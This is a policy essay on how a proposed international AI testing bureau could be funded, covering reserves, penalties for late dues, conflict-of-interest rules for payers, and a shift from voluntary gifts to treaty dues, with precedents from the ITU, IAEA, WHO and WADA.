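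The ITU does not normally start a donor's project until it has secured the full financing and the donor has deposited the money due under the agreed schedule. If an instalment is late, the Secretary-General can stop work at once, and the donor must bear the damages. The ITU also charges interest of at least 6 percent a year on late voluntary payments.

These rules keep one donor's failure to pay from using up money that others gave, but they could also stop an AI test halfway through and leave its results worthless. The bureau could use flexible money to finish work already under way and refuse to start anything new for that donor.

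Donors can make their pledges together or at different times. According to PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO*, a working group of WHO members recommended in 2022 exploring a replenishment mechanism, in which donors regularly pledge as a group. WHO has since held an investment round for 2025 to 2028. Governments promised another $170 million at an event in May 2025, according to Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*. Spread over four years, that is only about 2 percent of WHO's yearly base budget.

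To keep its pledges from all expiring at once, the bureau could hold a pledging meeting every year and bring a quarter of its four-year agreements up for renewal at each one.

In May 2025, WHO could say that it had secured 60 percent of its 2026–2027 base budget, more than seven months before the first payments were due. The bureau could track a similar measure. If by the middle of the year it has signed agreements for less than half of the next year's projects, it should stop hiring for them.

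### Building and guarding the reserve

If payers who owe 45 percent of the dues refuse to pay for a year, the bureau's permanent tasks lose €16.2 million, which a reserve of €18 million would cover. If the refusal continues, the bureau starts the second year with the remaining €1.8 million plus €19.8 million in dues from the other payers, and runs out of money in early August. Covering two full years would take a reserve of €32.4 million. The €18 million reserve gives the bureau one year to find new payers, raise the others' dues or shrink in an orderly way.

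The bureau could fill the reserve by adding 10 percent to everyone's dues, which would take five years, or by keeping any surplus until the reserve was full. It could also ask members for advances in proportion to their dues, as the IAEA does for its Working Capital Fund. The IAEA credits each advance to the member that made it, so a finance ministry can treat the payment more like a deposit than a fee. The bureau has to fill the reserve while relations are good. If the two largest payers had already stopped paying, they would presumably refuse the advance too, and the bureau would collect €9.9 million instead of €18 million.

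Borrowing could cover a short funding gap. The ITU's regulations provide for advances from the government of Switzerland, where it has its headquarters. An AI body that relied on its host country for loans would be better off in one without a leading AI company.

Members will be tempted to spend the reserve in ordinary years. The ITU's Council can withdraw money from its Reserve Account to balance the budget or to lower members' contributions, but it has to take into account a minimum level set by the union's highest body. The bureau could have stricter rules. Its director could draw up to three months of permanent costs when dues were late, the board would have to approve anything more, and nobody could use the reserve to reduce dues.

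A good reserve may make a government that wants to withhold money feel freer to do so, because nothing visible would happen for a year. Donors may also ask why a body with €18 million in the bank needs more. The bureau can address both problems by publishing, for each of its three largest payers, how many months the reserve would last if that payer stopped paying. If the reserve falls in a year when everyone has paid, members are using it to hide a budget that is too small.

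### Making late payment costly

Interest is the mildest penalty for late payment. The ITU charges 3 percent a year on late dues from the fourth month of its financial year and 6 percent from the seventh. At those rates, a member that owed the bureau €9 million, a quarter of all members' dues, and paid on 31 December would owe another €337,500. A treasury might well accept that charge, which is less than 4 percent of the bill.

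Interest on arrears also has no effect unless the body charges it. The Asian-Pacific Postal Union, a regional body for postal services, has the same rates in its rules but has never applied them, according to APPU's *Future management of arrears in contributions* (2025). Its only case of arrears, Nauru's, showed that it had no procedure for managing them, and its executive council noted that it is better to have a system before it is needed.

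Taking away a debtor's vote or council seat works only if the debtor values it. The Universal Postal Union can take away a debtor's vote and its right to sit on the union's councils, and can spread repayment over ten years or more. The regional union considered copying these sanctions but decided against it, because a vote in its congress matters less and all its members sit on its executive council automatically.

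WADA's penalty for not paying is faster, but it did not get the United States, a large contributor, to pay. According to International Business Times' *US Withholds $3.6 Mln Payment To WADA After No Audit*, representatives of a country that has not paid by 31 December lose their seats on WADA's two governing bodies the next day, with no vote needed. The United States was withholding its dues because of how WADA had handled doping cases, most recently one involving 23 Chinese swimmers. It lost its seat on the executive committee but still refused to pay, and by November 2026 it owed $11.4 million.

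The penalty did little harm to anyone the American government had to answer to. USADA, the US Anti-Doping Agency, pointed out that the unpaid dues would not affect American athletes' right to compete. In March 2026, after removing fines from the proposal, WADA considered barring officials from major sporting events if their governments had not paid. Pells reported that a former White House drug policy director called the idea "ludicrous". The ban would probably be hard to enforce against an American president at an Olympics in Los Angeles.

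WADA's faster penalty is still worth copying. Under the IAEA's rule, a member keeps its vote until it owes two years' dues. A member responsible for 25 percent of the bureau's dues would therefore keep its vote until it owed €18 million, the bureau's entire reserve. Under WADA's rule, it would lose its seat after failing to pay one year's dues, or €9 million. The penalty should also apply automatically, because other members may hesitate to vote against a powerful government.

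An AI body might have more to withhold than WADA did. Governments will want a say in what it tests and an early look at results for other countries' models, and a government that pays late could lose both. The bureau should still send late payers urgent safety warnings, since withholding those would endanger people who had no part in the dispute.

The rules need an exception for members that try to pay and can't. Russia says sanctions and banking restrictions have prevented its payments to WADA, and that a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen one. The bureau could suspend penalties for a member that puts the money in an agreed blocked account, but the bureau would have to budget as if the money had not arrived.

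The yearly collection rate gives too little warning that penalties are failing. The IAEA collected 97 percent of its 2024 dues, but by November 2025 it was seriously short of cash. Payment dates would show trouble sooner. If a member that used to pay in February pays in October, the bureau should ask why before the next budget.

### Keeping payers away from tests that concern them

A company or government that pays for tests should have no part in choosing, running or grading tests of its own models. The simplest way for the bureau to ensure this is to take no money from AI companies, but it would then lose a large source of income and perhaps some access to equipment. Alternatively, it could accept company money only for work that does not judge companies, such as training officials from poorer countries. Limiting this money to 10 percent of the budget would allow €6 million a year, equal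 to a quarter of project spending. No test would stop if the companies withdrew the money.

Companies could also pay fixed fees. Private companies and other organisations can join the ITU as Sector Members, and their contributions form part of its ordinary budget. They choose how much to pay from a scale of classes, but it would be unwise for a body that tests companies to let them choose their fees. The bureau could set each fee by the company's size, collect it before choosing the year's tests and put it in a common pool.

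The IAEA's four criteria for accepting gifts are too weak for an AI safety body. They apply to private donors as well as governments, but none covers whether the donor has an interest in the result. For equipment and services, the IAEA also drops the criterion on whether a donor's conditions would hamper the work. An AI body would have to be stricter about gifts in kind than about money, because a developer that donated computing power might be able to see which tests the body was running.

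The best precedent is in sport, where a WADA working group recommended that a host country's anti-doping agency should not plan the tests at a major event, choose which athletes to test or manage the results, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026) describes a draft under which the host agency's staff also should not take samples from their own country's athletes. They could still help with logistics and investigations and share local knowledge. In November 2026, WADA's board approved restrictions on test planning and athlete selection.

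The same division of work would suit AI. A government institute in a company's home country could provide secure rooms, computers and advice on local law. Staff from other countries would choose the tests, run them and write the report. The testing team would lose some expertise, since many of the people who know a model best work for its developer or live nearby. Those people could still answer the testers' questions, and a record of their answers would be published.

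Rules about who may take part can't stop a government from withholding money after a finding it dislikes. A US law of February 2026 halts US payments to WADA until an outside audit shows that WADA's governing bodies are doing their duty, according to Steptoe's *US tensions with WADA continue against an Olympic backdrop*. The law puts pressure on a testing body, but the complaint behind it has some basis, because WADA had accepted Chinese regulators' word that the swimmers were contaminated by accident.

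The bureau could address complaints of this kind by having outsiders regularly review how it handles cases, on dates that no payer controls. The ITU and the IAEA appoint the head of a member state's national audit office, or the office itself, to examine their accounts. An AI body would also need technical reviewers. It should suspect that payers are influencing its tests if companies that fund it get advance notice of tests, or if reports on their models take longer to appear than reports on others.

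### Starting with gifts and moving to dues

Dues usually require a treaty, which may take years to come into force. AI testing has to start sooner, so the bureau would have to rely on voluntary contributions at first. But its founders could agree from the start on a suggested share for each member, as the IAEA does for its Technical Cooperation Fund.

That fund is some evidence that suggesting a share for each member works. The agency may have to cut the programme if members pay less of their targets than expected, but as of 2023 it had not done so since 2011, according to Mayhew and Kirsten. However, the agency considers members' payment records when it allocates projects, so members that want projects have a reason to pay. A country that hosts an AI company might have no such reason. The fund also usually falls short of covering all the planned work.

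The bureau could shorten the negotiation over a scale of contributions by borrowing from the ITU, whose member states choose their own class of contribution and then owe that sum as a debt that bears interest. The bureau's members could do the same until they agreed on a formula. Payments could then begin before members had settled 100 countries' shares, although rich states might choose low classes and the bureau would still need a treaty to make the debt legally binding.

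Funding that starts as voluntary may also stay that way. The IAEA's Board promised in 2002 to review how nuclear security was funded within two years, and donors still supply most of the money. A promise to review funding doesn't commit members to any outcome, and those who like the existing arrangement only have to block a decision to keep it.

The founders can reverse this by making dues the default. The treaty could set dues at €12 million in the third year, €24 million in the fourth and €36 million in the fifth, unless two thirds of the members voted to stop an increase. In May 2022, 16 months after setting up a working group, WHO's members agreed on a schedule for raising dues, though they still vote on each increase. The IAEA has used longer timetables. In 1971 it gave developing countries a discount on the cost of safeguards, and since 2006 it has been phasing out the discount over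 seven to 25 years, with the longest period for the least developed countries.

A timetable does not legally bind states that have not ratified the treaty, so governments that dislike it may delay ratification. The founders could require the bureau to close if dues had not begun by a certain year, but this would give any large state that wanted it gone a reason to wait. Freezing the number of permanent posts until dues began would be safer. Testing would continue, and members who wanted more of it would have to press the others to ratify. If gifts were still paying for every tester by the third year, the plan would already be failing, even if the bureau had plenty of money.
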